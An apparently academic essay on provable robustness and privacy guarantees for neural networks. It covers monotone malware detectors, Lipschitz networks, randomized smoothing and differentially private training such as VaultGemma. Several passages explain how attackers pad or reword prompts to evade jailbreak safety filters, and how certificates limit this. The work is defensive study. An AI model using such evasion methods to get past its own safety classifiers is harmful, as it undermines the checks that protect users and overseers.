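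Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he isn't a neutral witness to what its model can do. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files from Bun in the copy of Anthropic's Claude Code on his own computer, which confirms that the new version is in wide use but not that it has fewer flaws. Bun was also unusually well suited to the experiment. Its tests are written in TypeScript, contain over a million checks, and could run against the new code unchanged. Most old software has no comparable tests, and Firefox is a much larger program.

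The translated program is also not free of memory errors by construction. About 4% of its Rust is in unsafe blocks, and it still depends on large C and C++ libraries, including its JavaScript engine. Sumner expects the unsafe portion to shrink as his team tidies up the translation, which they deliberately kept close to the original. For now, a use-after-free can originate only in some 27,000 marked lines or in the libraries, whereas before it could originate anywhere in the program.

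In a stronger version of Mozilla's hope, an AI reviews every change before release and misses nothing. No new flaws would then reach users, and b would be zero without a new language. Such review can work. For example, a second copy of the model found the use-after-free at the C library's border. But the reviewer is itself a neural network, and no one has a theorem about what it will overlook. Its approval is therefore supported by a track record rather than by a proof like the one behind the compiler's refusal of line 3.

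## Network architectures that rule out an error for every setting of the weights

A few kinds of neural network have a property that is proven to hold for every input. Their architecture, the arithmetic that engineers choose for the layers, can only express functions with that property, so the trained network has it whatever the training data contained and however badly training went. This is the closest thing neural networks have to a type system. Rust's compiler rejects a bad program after someone has written it, whereas training a constrained architecture cannot produce a network without the property.

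Engineers know how to build only narrow properties into a network's architecture, and each has an exact formula. The one with the longest record against real attackers comes from malware detection.

### Scores that additions cannot lower

Antivirus tools often inspect a program without running it. They list its features, such as the permissions it requests and the functions it calls, and a classifier turns the list into a score. Suppose a detector for phone apps adds 3 points if an app sends text messages and 2 if it reads the contact list, and subtracts 4 if it contains a calendar, because calendars are common in harmless apps. It flags any app with at least 4 points. A malicious app that sends texts and reads contacts scores 5. If its author adds a calendar that nobody will open, the score drops to 1 and the detector no longer flags the app. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro,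 2026) traces this trick to spammers' "good words", which defeated spam filters more than twenty years ago.

A monotone classifier's score never falls when a feature rises. A network is monotone if none of its weights is negative and its activation, the nonlinear function at the end of each layer, is increasing. To prove this, let x be the original app's list of features, with 1 for present and 0 for absent, and let x′ be the list after the attacker's additions, so that x ≤ x′ in every position. Each layer multiplies its input by weights W, adds constants b and applies the activation σ.

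1. No weight is negative, so Wx + b ≤ Wx′ + b in every position.
2. The activation is increasing, so σ(Wx + b) ≤ σ(Wx′ + b).
3. The same two steps apply at every later layer, so the final scores satisfy f(x) ≤ f(x′).

If the original app was over the threshold, the padded one is too. The argument resembles the preservation lemma for programs, with layers in place of execution steps, because each layer preserves the ordering that the next one requires.

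Engineers can keep the weights non-negative by computing each one as w = log(1 + e^θ), which is positive for every θ, so training can adjust θ freely.

### What monotone detectors catch, and what they miss

The theorem protects a detector only if attackers can't lower its features. In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) examined which of 13 categories of feature in Windows programs an attacker could easily change, and in which direction, and kept eight. An attacker can easily import an extra library, but removing one that the malware uses may break it. Anyone can strip Microsoft's signature from a program, but a malware author can't easily obtain one, so the team set that feature to 1 when the signature is missing. They discarded the internet addresses that a program contacts, because an attacker can change those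 at will.

Their classifier consisted of 1,000 small decision trees, not a neural network, but the trees obeyed the same monotone constraint. They trained it on scans made before a given date and tested it on scans made just after, repeating this for five dates. At a false alarm rate of about 1%, it caught 61.9% of malware on average, compared with 74.6% for an ordinary classifier. The gap ranged from 8 to 20 percentage points depending on the date. Some of it probably comes from the discarded features, which the ordinary classifier still used, but the experiment did not separate their effect from that of the constraint.

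Incer and colleagues also recovered most of the loss by combining the monotone classifier with an ordinary one. They flagged a program if either classifier did, and made both stricter to keep false alarms near 1%. Together the two caught 73%. Attackers who only add things can never hide the 56% that the monotone classifier catches, but the other 17% are as easy to hide as before. A developer can attach a guarantee to part of a detector's output and still use the unprotected part to catch attackers who don't adapt.

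Later work shows how much the performance penalty depends on the design. Herzog and colleagues tested detectors on 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024. They trained on the first year, reported results for the last 30 months, and let each detector learn from 400 newly labelled apps a month. Their attackers inserted up to 100 fragments of code from harmless apps, and the strongest attacker knew the whole model. The table gives each detector's F1 score and the average share of detected malware that the strongest attacker disguised. The F1 score runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that were correct.

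| Detector | F1 without attack | Malware disguised by the strongest attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 37.5 | 100.0% |
| Same network, output layer non-negative | 17.5 | 100.0% |
| Same network, all layers non-negative | 13.1 | 0.0% |
| Set-based network, unconstrained | 48.1 | 96.5% |
| Set-based network, monotone (MalSets) | 38.4 | 0.0% |

In the second row, only some of the network's layers were constrained. Additions could still lower values inside the earlier layers, so the detector gained no protection, despite losing half its F1 score. Constraining every layer did protect the detector, but hardly anyone would use the result.

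MalSets avoids most of that loss by requiring non-negative weights only in its last layer. It first runs each feature separately through a small network with unrestricted weights, which produces 200 numbers. For each of the 200 positions, it keeps the largest number that any feature produced. Adding a feature only adds a candidate for each maximum, so no maximum can fall. The last layer combines the 200 maxima with non-negative weights, so the score can't fall either. The 0.0% in the table follows from this argument, and the experiment mainly confirms that the code implements it correctly.

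MalSets still scores about a fifth lower than the same model without the monotonic constraint, because no feature can lower an app's score in a monotone detector. If a malicious app's visible features all appear in some harmless app, the harmless app scores at least as high, so the detector cannot flag the malicious app without also flagging the harmless one. MalSets uses the text of every feature, including names that first appeared after training, so it can distinguish more apps than a detector with a fixed list of 10,000 features.

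The drop in performance can also be much smaller or much larger. In a test on a small collection of PDF files, *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) reports an average accuracy of 99% with under 2% false alarms for monotone classifiers, compared with 99.9% and 0.07% for an ordinary network. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz found a larger drop in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025), using 40 features of Windows programs chosen for being hard to manipulate. An ordinary network using these features ranked a random malicious program above a random harmless one 89.9% of the time, compared with 69.0% for a monotone network and 50% for guessing.

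Both networks withstood every attack in the trial, which ran eight kinds of attack on 200 samples with a minute for each. The monotone network is also proven to withstand every attack that only raises the features.

### Where the monotone guarantee stops

Gimenez and colleagues also ran a monotone network on EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features. It withstood the attacks on only 71.5% of samples, compared with 82.0% for the ordinary network. This did not contradict the theorem, because additions to a program can lower some of the EMBER features. EMBER includes the proportion of a file that each byte value makes up, so adding text full of one letter reduces the proportion of every other letter. The trusted base of a monotone detector therefore includes the network's arithmetic, the code that extracts the features, and somebody's judgement about what attackers can't easily undo.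 No compiler checks that judgement, and it can become outdated as attackers' tools improve.

Gimenez and colleagues also prove a converse, that any detector resistant to a given set of transformations is equivalent to a monotone detector on some other set of features. This result has limited practical use, because the proof builds the new features by ordering programs according to the score the robust detector already gives them. It shows that suitable features exist if a robust detector does, but doesn't help find either.

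Attackers can do more than add features. Microsoft writes in its account of monotone models that an attacker would have to remove malicious features to evade one. Incer and colleagues expect that malware authors could often find another way to do what a library function does, with some effort, and they present their method as increasing that effort. Herzog and colleagues exclude from their threat model the removal or disguise of features, as well as poisoning, in which an attacker plants misleading examples in the training data. A poisoned detector is still monotone, but it may give harmless apps high scores.

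Within those limits, a monotone detector meets most of the criteria that a memory-safe language meets. It rules out any drop in score after an addition, a behaviour that can be defined without listing attacks. The guarantee covers every input and any number of additions, and it comes from the form of the weights rather than from training. It also blocks an attack that people use. Monotonicity suits malware detection because the attacker has to keep the program working, and so must leave many of its features unchanged. A jailbreak filter could be monotone in the same way, so that padding a harmful prompt with harmless sentences would never lower its score. But someone writing a prompt can usually reword the harmful part without losing anything, which would remove the features that the filter detects.

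### Symmetry built into the network

Engineers can also build symmetry into a network's architecture. A network is invariant under a change to its input if the change never affects the output. It is equivariant if the output changes to match. For example, when a photo of a cat shifts ten pixels to the left, the outline the network draws around the cat does too. In symbols, a network f is equivariant if f(g·x) = g·f(x) for every input x and every change g in a fixed collection, such as all shifts or all quarter turns.

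One way to get invariance is to average. Let f be any image classifier and let r turn an image by 90 degrees. Define a new classifier:

F(x) = ¼ [ f(x) + f(rx) + f(r²x) + f(r³x) ]

Suppose a network computes f(x) + f(rx) + f(r²x) + f(r³x), where r rotates the image x by a quarter turn. If the image is already rotated by a quarter turn, the terms become f(rx), f(r²x), f(r³x) and f(r⁴x). Four quarter turns restore the original image, so the last term is f(x) and the sum is the same for any weights in f. Other designs build the symmetry into each layer, as convolutional networks do for shifts by using the same weights at every position in the image.

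F can never recognize an upright cat and miss the same cat on its side, but if it mistakes the upright cat for a dog, it makes the same mistake in all four positions. The theorem doesn't cover a turn of 45 degrees or a few altered pixels. Herzog and colleagues' experiments show the limits of this kind of guarantee. Their network takes the features of an app as a set, so the order of the features cannot affect its score, whatever the weights. Rearranging the features would not have helped attackers, but adding features disguised 96.5% of the malware when the last layer was unconstrained.

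The equation f(g·x) = g·f(x) defines the property exactly, and it holds for every input because of the arithmetic of the layers. The trusted base is mostly the code for those layers, and small details in it can break the guarantee. For example, a convolution respects shifts exactly if the image wraps around at its edges, but many networks fill the edges with zeros, which breaks the equation near the border. The guarantee also covers only the chosen transformations, such as quarter turns, and attackers seldom limit themselves to those. A symmetry can also be wrong for the task, since a classifier of handwritten digits that ignores half turns cannot tell a 6 from a 9.

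### Limits on how fast the output can change

A Lipschitz bound addresses adversarial examples directly, by limiting how far a small change to the input can move the output. A function f has Lipschitz bound L if, for all inputs x and x′,

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

Here ‖·‖ is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of a vector's squared entries. The output can move at most L times as far as the input. The smallest such L is the function's Lipschitz constant.

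Bounds for layers multiply. If g has bound L₁ and f has bound L₂, then

‖f(g(x)) − f(g(x′))‖ ≤ L₂ ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ L₂L₁ ‖x − x′‖

For a layer that multiplies by a weight matrix, the Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. Common activation functions have a constant of 1. Multiplying the layers' constants therefore gives a bound for the whole network, but the product grows quickly. If each of 32 layers has a bound of 1.5, the product exceeds 400,000.

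A bound on the output's movement gives a safe distance for the label. A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the highest. Suppose its top score on image x leads the runner-up by a margin m, and an attacker adds a change δ to the image. Let c be the resulting change in the list of scores, so ‖c‖ ≤ L‖δ‖. The attacker wants the top score to fall and some rival score to rise until they meet. The most efficient way is to move both by the same amount t. That closes the gap by 2t and gives c a length of √(t² + t²) = √2·t, so the gap closes by at most √2 times the length of c. The label therefore cannot change as long as √2·L‖δ‖ < m, or

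‖δ‖ < m / (√2·L)

With a margin of 0.5 and L = 1, the safe radius is 0.5 / 1.414, or about 0.35. Multiplying all the scores by ten would not enlarge the radius, because the margin and L would both grow tenfold.

How significant a change of 0.35 is depends on the image. Researchers usually scale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, and a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. An attacker with a budget of 0.35 could change one value by about 90 of the 255 steps on the usual brightness scale, or every value by about 1.6 steps.

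*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of ten years of work on these networks, points out that every feed-forward network made of standard layers has some Lipschitz bound, except for those with the attention layers discussed below. The challenge is to know the bound and to train a network whose margins are large compared with it. Once the bound is known, certifying a new image takes a single run of the network and doesn't require the correct label.

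### Certified accuracy on images

The usual way to keep the product of the layers' bounds small is to make each bound 1. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, do this with orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. An ordinary training step would leave the matrices no longer orthogonal, so they instead update each matrix by multiplying it by a small rotation. They prove that, when images wrap round at the edges, a filter that slides over a single channel preserves all distances only if it just shifts the image, possibly reversing its sign. This rules out blurring and edge detection, so their network mixes information from neighbouring pixels by shifting parts of it sideways and up and down.

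The results below are for two standard tests. CIFAR-10 has small images in ten classes, and ImageNet has photographs in 1,000 classes. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly with a safe radius of at least the stated distance.

| Test | Distance | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 (0.14) | 92.7% | 81.7% |
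| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 (0.42) | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 (0.14) | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The ImageNet results at the two distances come from separately trained models, and the CIFAR-10 model also trained on artificially generated images. Ordinary networks have for years scored above 95% on CIFAR-10 and above 80% on ImageNet, so the constraint lowers accuracy a little on CIFAR-10 and a great deal on ImageNet. Larger networks do better, but the gains come slowly. The ImageNet models have two billion weights, yet at the smaller distance the result is only half a point above the 40.7% reached by an earlier Lipschitz network with 86 million weights and extra generated training images. The improvement at distance 1 is larger, about eight points over the previous best Lipschitz network.

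Certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under attack, since an image without a certificate might still be safe. The product of layer bounds can overstate how sensitive the network is near that image. Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing, which averages a network's answers over noisy copies of the input, currently hold the best results against changes of limited Euclidean length, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026).

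The guarantee for labels is weaker than the one for monotone scores. The architecture limits how much a change to the input can change the output, for every input and every setting of the weights. But whether a particular image has a large margin depends on training. No architecture could give every image a safe radius of some fixed size, because any classifier that uses more than one class has a border between classes, and a tiny step can change the class of an image just beside it. Type soundness has no such exceptions. A Lipschitz classifier can at least identify the images with a small radius, so that a person can check them.

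The trusted base includes the computer's rounding. LipNeXt's small rotations are approximate, so the weight matrices drift slightly from exact orthogonality, and the training program corrects them after each pass through the data. The certificate assumes a Lipschitz bound of exactly 1. The error is probably tiny, but an attacker targets the real network, whose bound may be slightly above 1.

The excluded class is also small compared with what people worry about. At distance 0.14, the certificate for a CIFAR-10 image does not cover making every pixel one brightness step lighter, an invisible change of length 0.22. It also doesn't cover a sticker on a road sign or a slightly tilted camera, which alter many pixels by a lot. Malware authors, as Gimenez and colleagues note, can make large changes as long as the program keeps working, since no one looks at its bytes.

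### Lipschitz bounds in transformers

Language models are transformers, whose attention layers are the exception that *Lipschitz Thinking* mentions. An attention layer compares the vectors that represent the words of a text to decide how much weight each word gets, then adds up the vectors with those weights. The input is therefore multiplied by itself, as in the function x². The slope of x² is 2x, which grows without limit, so no single L works for all x. Similarly, the larger the vectors entering an attention layer, the more a small change can affect the result. Hu and colleagues avoided attention for this reason.

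In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) tried to maintain a Lipschitz bound, a limit on how much a change in the input can change the output, while training transformers. They rescaled the comparisons inside attention and limited the size of the vectors that enter it, which gives the attention layer a bound. Transformers also add each block's output to its input, so the overall bound can double at every layer even if each block has a bound of 1. To prevent this, they replaced the sum with a weighted average that gives most of the weight to the block's input. After every training step, they shrank any weight matrix that stretched vectors by more than a fixed limit.

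This worked well on a small scale. A model with 2 million weights, trained on Shakespeare, had a bound below 2 and predicted 60% of the next characters correctly. Its error was lower than a published baseline's, though Newhouse and colleagues warn that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned.

They then trained a transformer with 145 million weights on text from the internet. With a bound of 10, it predicted 21.2% of the next tokens (words or pieces of words) correctly, against 39.4% for an ordinary transformer. Looser limits on the weight matrices raised accuracy to 36.5%, but they also raised the bound to 10¹¹⁰. To match the ordinary model, they needed four times as much training text, and the bound reached 10²⁶⁴. Dividing any plausible margin by that number gives a safe radius far smaller than the rounding error in the computer's arithmetic, so the certificate is true but has no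 practical use.

The real Lipschitz constant may be far lower than the bound. The largest value that Newhouse and colleagues saw inside this model, over 393,000 tokens, was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model, so the network seems to operate far from its worst case. They multiplied layer bounds, which is simple but looser than some other methods, though computing the exact constant is intractable for large networks. They also found evidence on small image classifiers that the bound matters in practice. Two networks had the same 45% accuracy on unaltered images, but the one with a bound of 15.2 kept more of its accuracy under attack than the one with a bound of 7,618.8. This shows less sensitivity to the attacks they ran, but it does not provide a useful certificate for a transformer.

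Even with a tight bound, it is unclear what distance should mean for text. The smallest edit an attacker can make is to swap, add or remove a token, and swapping one word for an unrelated one moves its vector a long way. A certificate would need a radius larger than that to cover even a single substitution, and a jailbreak may rewrite the whole prompt. A radius that large would also sometimes be undesirable, because adding "not" to an instruction is a tiny edit, yet a model that follows instructions has to give a completely different answer.

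## Guarantees from added noise: randomized smoothing and private training

Monotone and Lipschitz networks get their guarantees from the arithmetic of their layers, so engineers must choose the architecture with the guarantee in mind. Random noise can give a guarantee to a network of any design. If the noise is large compared with the change an attacker makes, the change is hard to detect in the output, and probability theory gives an exact limit on its effect. Randomized smoothing adds noise to each input while the network is in use, to defend against adversarial examples. Differentially private training adds noise while the network learns, which limits what the finished model can reveal about any one item of training data.

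### A vote over noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any image classifier f. To classify an image x, a program makes many copies of it, adds independent random noise to every pixel value in each copy, runs f on all the copies and returns the most common answer. The noise follows the normal distribution, and its standard deviation σ sets its strength. Suppose f returns its most common answer with probability pA and the runner-up with probability pB. Then no change to x of Euclidean length less than R can alter the result of the vote, where

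R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ turns a probability back into the matching z. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so if σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

Apart from the two probabilities, the formula contains nothing about f, which could be a network with a billion weights or a random function. To see why, take the case of two classes, A and B. The noisy copies of x form a cloud around it, and f answers A on 90% of the cloud. An attacker who adds a change δ shifts the whole cloud by δ. The worst possible f is the one that loses the most votes for A when the cloud moves, and Cohen and colleagues prove that it is a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with every B answer on the far side. For this f, the share of A votes after the shift is

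Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ)

With the numbers above, a change of length 0.3 cuts the share from 90% to 75%, and a change of 0.64 cuts it to 50%, where A loses its majority. Every other f keeps at least as many votes. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the radius cannot be improved, because for any longer change, some classifier with the same two probabilities would give a different answer.

The formula also follows from a Lipschitz bound. Let hA(x) be the share of votes for A at image x. Later work, which Cohen and colleagues mention, showed that Φ⁻¹(hA(x)) has a Lipschitz bound of 1/σ, and the same holds for every other class. A perturbation δ therefore narrows the gap between the top two classes' Φ⁻¹ values by at most 2‖δ‖/σ. Setting that amount equal to the original gap and solving for ‖δ‖ gives R. Adding noise imposes from outside the network the kind of limit that LipNeXt's engineers had to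 build into every layer.

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it. In the 2019 experiments, it ran the network on 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the top class, then on 100,000 new ones to count how often that class came up. A standard statistical formula turned the count into a lower bound on pA, with at most a 0.1% chance of being too high. If the bound was 0.5 or less, the program abstained. The number of copies also limits the radius, because even if all 100,000 get the same label, the lower bound is only 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ.

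The 0.1% applies to each image, so among a million certificates up to 1,000 might be false. Hu and colleagues consider even this rate too high for security uses that need an absolute guarantee. But the network is not part of the trusted base, so if the random number generator, the counting and the statistics are correct, the certificate holds however badly the network was trained.

### Certified accuracy and its price

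A badly trained network still gets a valid certificate, but the radius is useless. An ordinary classifier isn't trained on very noisy images and labels them erratically, so pA is low. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained theirs on noisy images. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) avoids this training by putting a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates images by removing noise step by step, in front of an ordinary classifier. The diffusion model cleans each noisy copy in a single step, and the classifier labels the result. Both networks were off the shelf, and the theorem covers the pair because it holds for any f.

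The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet photographs at four distances.

| Distance | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Carlini and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 71.1% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 54.3% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 29.5% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 13.1% |

At distance 1, Hu and colleagues' Lipschitz network reached 22.4%, so smoothing is well ahead on photographs. However, each row of the table uses the noise level that suits its distance, and no single classifier achieves the whole column. Sun, Mao and Vechev reran the 2022 method at fixed noise levels in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025). With σ = 0.5, it certified 52.4% of photographs at distance 1 and none at distance 2. With σ = 1, it certified 24.0% at distance 2 but only 37.4% at distance 1, and accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 74.4% to 56.0%.

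Sun and colleagues have a second smoothed network choose the noise level for each image, and prove that the certificate still holds if the choice is also certified. Their version reached 48.0% at distance 1 and 17.0% at distance 2. At distance 1 it beat the previous method of adapting the noise, but at distance 2 the older method did better, with 25.2%. The plain classifier with σ = 0.5 still did better at every distance up to 1.5.

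Some headline figures may also overstate progress. Researchers often report the average certified radius over all test images. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) proved that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average radius. They also found that training methods which raised the average made models less robust on hard images.

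Randomized smoothing also takes a lot of computing time. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph. Classifying a photograph without a certificate, by a vote of 100 noisy copies, took 0.15 seconds, but the program abstained on 12% of photographs. *DensePure* (2022) raised certified accuracy by an average of 7% by running the full diffusion process several times for each noisy copy. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025), Lei, Berner and colleagues found that DensePure took 52 minutes for a single image. They trained one network to denoise and classify each noisy copy in a single pass, and report certified accuracy 5.3% higher on average than DensePure's with about 1/85 of the computation. Their method still needs thousands of passes per image because it classifies thousands of noisy copies.

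Some shortcuts replace the sampling, but they can lose the guarantee. *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) used a learned prediction in place of most of the counting, and the predicted radius was too large for about a fifth of test images, by roughly 30% on average. A certificate with too large a radius is false. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, treat the network as linear near the image and sample from the resulting approximation, which takes much less computation. They argue that their certificates remain valid and report speedups of up to 494 times on small devices. But their statistical bound is on votes drawn from the approximation, so the trusted base now includes an assumption the original theorem did not need, about how the network behaves near each image.

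### High dimensions and harmless changes

A given radius allows less change per pixel in a larger image when an attacker spreads the change over every pixel. A standard ImageNet photograph has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, and a change of t to all of them has length t × √150,528, or 388t. A radius of 0.64 therefore covers such a change only if t is at most 0.64/388, which is 0.4 of one brightness step.

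Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that using a different kind of noise can't help much. For any noise that is symmetric, continuous and independent for each of the d values, the largest certifiable change to every value at once shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, their bound for a photograph is 0.7 of a brightness step. Normal noise already achieves more than half of that.

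More noise would raise the limit, and Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more of it, since a viewer can still make out a grainy object when it covers more pixels. That offsets some of the loss. But *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) shows that if the set of images f assigns to some class is narrow, noise with a large σ falls mostly outside it, and past a certain σ the smoothed classifier never returns that class.

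Like Lipschitz certificates, smoothing certificates do not cover many changes that would not matter to a person, such as a slight tilt of the camera. Making every value in a photograph two brightness steps lighter is a change of length 3.04, which is beyond the last row of the table. The radius is already the largest that can be proved from the two probabilities alone, so extending the certificate to such changes would require knowing more about f.

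### Certificates for text

Words have no brightness to perturb, so researchers who apply smoothing to text delete or mask words at random instead. Suppose a program classifies a 100-word product review by showing a network ten of its words, chosen at random, with the others masked. It repeats this many times and takes a vote. An attacker swaps five words. A random choice of ten misses all five with probability

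(90/100) × (89/99) × (88/98) × (87/97) × (86/96) = 0.58

In those cases the network receives the same input as before the attack, so the attack can change at most 42% of the votes. If 95% of the votes were originally "positive", at least 53% still are, and the label cannot change. If the attacker swaps six words, the guaranteed share falls to 47% and the certificate fails.

Like the argument for images, this one holds for any network, and for any replacement words. But it only helps with tasks that a network can do from a tenth of the text. A few words often reveal whether a review is positive, but seldom whether an email authorizes a payment.

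Another scheme defends against text that attackers append to a prompt. A safety filter checks the full prompt and every version with one to 20 words cut from the end, and the program refuses if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker appends up to 20 words to a prompt that the filter would have caught, one of the shortened versions is the original prompt, so the program is certain to refuse. As with a monotone malware detector, such padding can't help an attacker evade detection.

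The guarantee requires much more computation when the added words can be anywhere. To undo five insertions at unknown places in a 105-word prompt, the filter would have to examine about 97 million shortened versions, and each one could trigger a false alarm on a harmless prompt. The guarantee also depends on the filter, a trained network, recognizing the original prompt as harmful, and no theorem proves that it will.

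These certificates cover a few changed words, or a somewhat longer addition in a known place. They don't cover a harmful request rewritten from scratch, or a web page that contains three paragraphs of planted instructions. They also certify a label, but a chatbot's reply is open-ended text, so there is usually no short list of answers to vote on.

### Differential privacy

An early guarantee for randomized smoothing borrowed its inequalities from differential privacy, a theory of how to publish results about a group of people without revealing much about any one of them. In neural networks, differential privacy concerns the training data, whereas smoothing concerns the input. Language models can memorize passages from their training data, including personal details, and reproduce them word for word. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a particular danger for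 models with published weights, because attackers can search them for as long as they like.

Let D and D′ be two sets of training data that are identical except that one of them contains an additional record. Let M(D) be the model that results from training on D, which varies from run to run because training involves random choices. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair in either order and every set S of possible models,

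Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Including a record can raise the probability of any outcome to at most e^ε times its value without the record, plus a tiny δ. A smaller ε means more privacy, and when ε and δ are both 0, the record has no influence on the model.

The definition doesn't mention attacks, but it limits them all. Suppose an attacker examines the finished model and guesses whether a certain record was in the training data. Let S be the set of models for which the attacker would answer "yes". The attacker's false-positive rate (FPR) is the probability of answering "yes" when the record was absent, Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the probability of answering "yes" when it was present, Pr[M(D) ∈ S]. Substituting these into the definition gives

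TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

For ε = 2, e^ε is 7.39. If δ is negligible, an attacker who wrongly flags 1% of absent records as present can therefore detect at most about 7.4% of the records that were present. No future attack can do better, because the bound holds for every set S. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) includes the general form of this property, called post-processing: any computation on the model that doesn't use the private data again leaves the guarantee intact. It still holds if the attacker reads the weights, queries the model a billion times or trains it further.

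The limit still allows an attacker who tolerates a false-positive rate of 12% to detect, in principle, 88% of the records. At ε = 8, e^ε is nearly 3,000 and the bound on the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate is far above 100%, so it excludes practically nothing, like the transformer's Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴.

### Clipping and noise

The standard private training method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. Ordinary training moves the weights by the average gradient of a batch of examples. An example's gradient is the list of weight changes that would reduce the error on it. DP-SGD adds two steps before the average:

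- Clipping: the program measures the length of each example's gradient gᵢ and shrinks any that is longer than a limit C, so that ĝᵢ = gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C).
- Noise: the program adds up the clipped gradients and adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σC to every entry.

For a batch of B examples, the weights move according to

g̃ = (1/B) · (ĝ₁ + ĝ₂ + … + noise)

Clipping limits how far any one example can push the sum of gradients, even an unusual example such as the only text containing somebody's medical history. The noise then obscures whether that example contributed. The training data is unchanged, and *LLM-CEG* (2026) describes the protection as acting entirely between the gradients and the weights.

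Each step reveals a little, so the privacy losses add up. Two steps with guarantees (ε₁, δ₁) and (ε₂, δ₂) together satisfy (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂), but over a long run engineers use accounting software that proves a much smaller total than the simple sum. Engineers analyse each step as a game against an attacker who knows everything except whether the record was there. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) describes an attacker who has both versions of the dataset, the noise level and the sampling rate, and has to work out which dataset produced the update. Real attackers know far less, so a proof against this one covers them too.

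### VaultGemma

Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion weights released in 2025, with DP-SGD from the start. Its guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Training ran for 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's specialized chips, and each step used an average of 517,989 sequences of 1,024 tokens.

Batches of that size reduce the effect of the noise on the average gradient. The noise added to each sum was only 0.61 times the clipping limit, which would hide a sequence poorly if an attacker knew which batch it was in. But the training data contains about 13 trillion tokens, or some 12.7 billion sequences, so a given sequence appears in roughly one batch in 25,000. The attacker doesn't know which batches those are, and the calculation of the privacy guarantee includes that uncertainty.

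Sinha and colleagues also tested the model for memorization. They took about a million samples of training text, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and checked whether it continued with the next 50, counting both exact copies and continuations that were at least 90% the same. VaultGemma showed no detectable memorization, while every earlier Gemma model without private training did. The test alone would be weak evidence because it tried only one way of extracting text from a small sample of the data, but its result agrees with a theorem that covers every method of extraction for a single sequence.

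The model lost a lot of ability in exchange. The table compares it with Gemma 3 1B, a newer Google model of the same size, and with the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), which has 1.5 billion weights. The last two rows, from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), give the average share of factual claims in the model's own writing that a checker could support.

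| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Factual accuracy, science topics | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |
| Factual accuracy, AI topics | 43.2% | 51.9% | 27.7% |

Sinha and colleagues estimate that private training is about five years behind ordinary training. The gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 probably overstates how much privacy hurts performance, since VaultGemma used the older data and recipe of Gemma 2, and nobody has published an otherwise identical model trained without the noise. The guarantee is partly responsible for VaultGemma's especially poor result on trivia, because it hardly allows a model to learn a fact that appears in only one training document.

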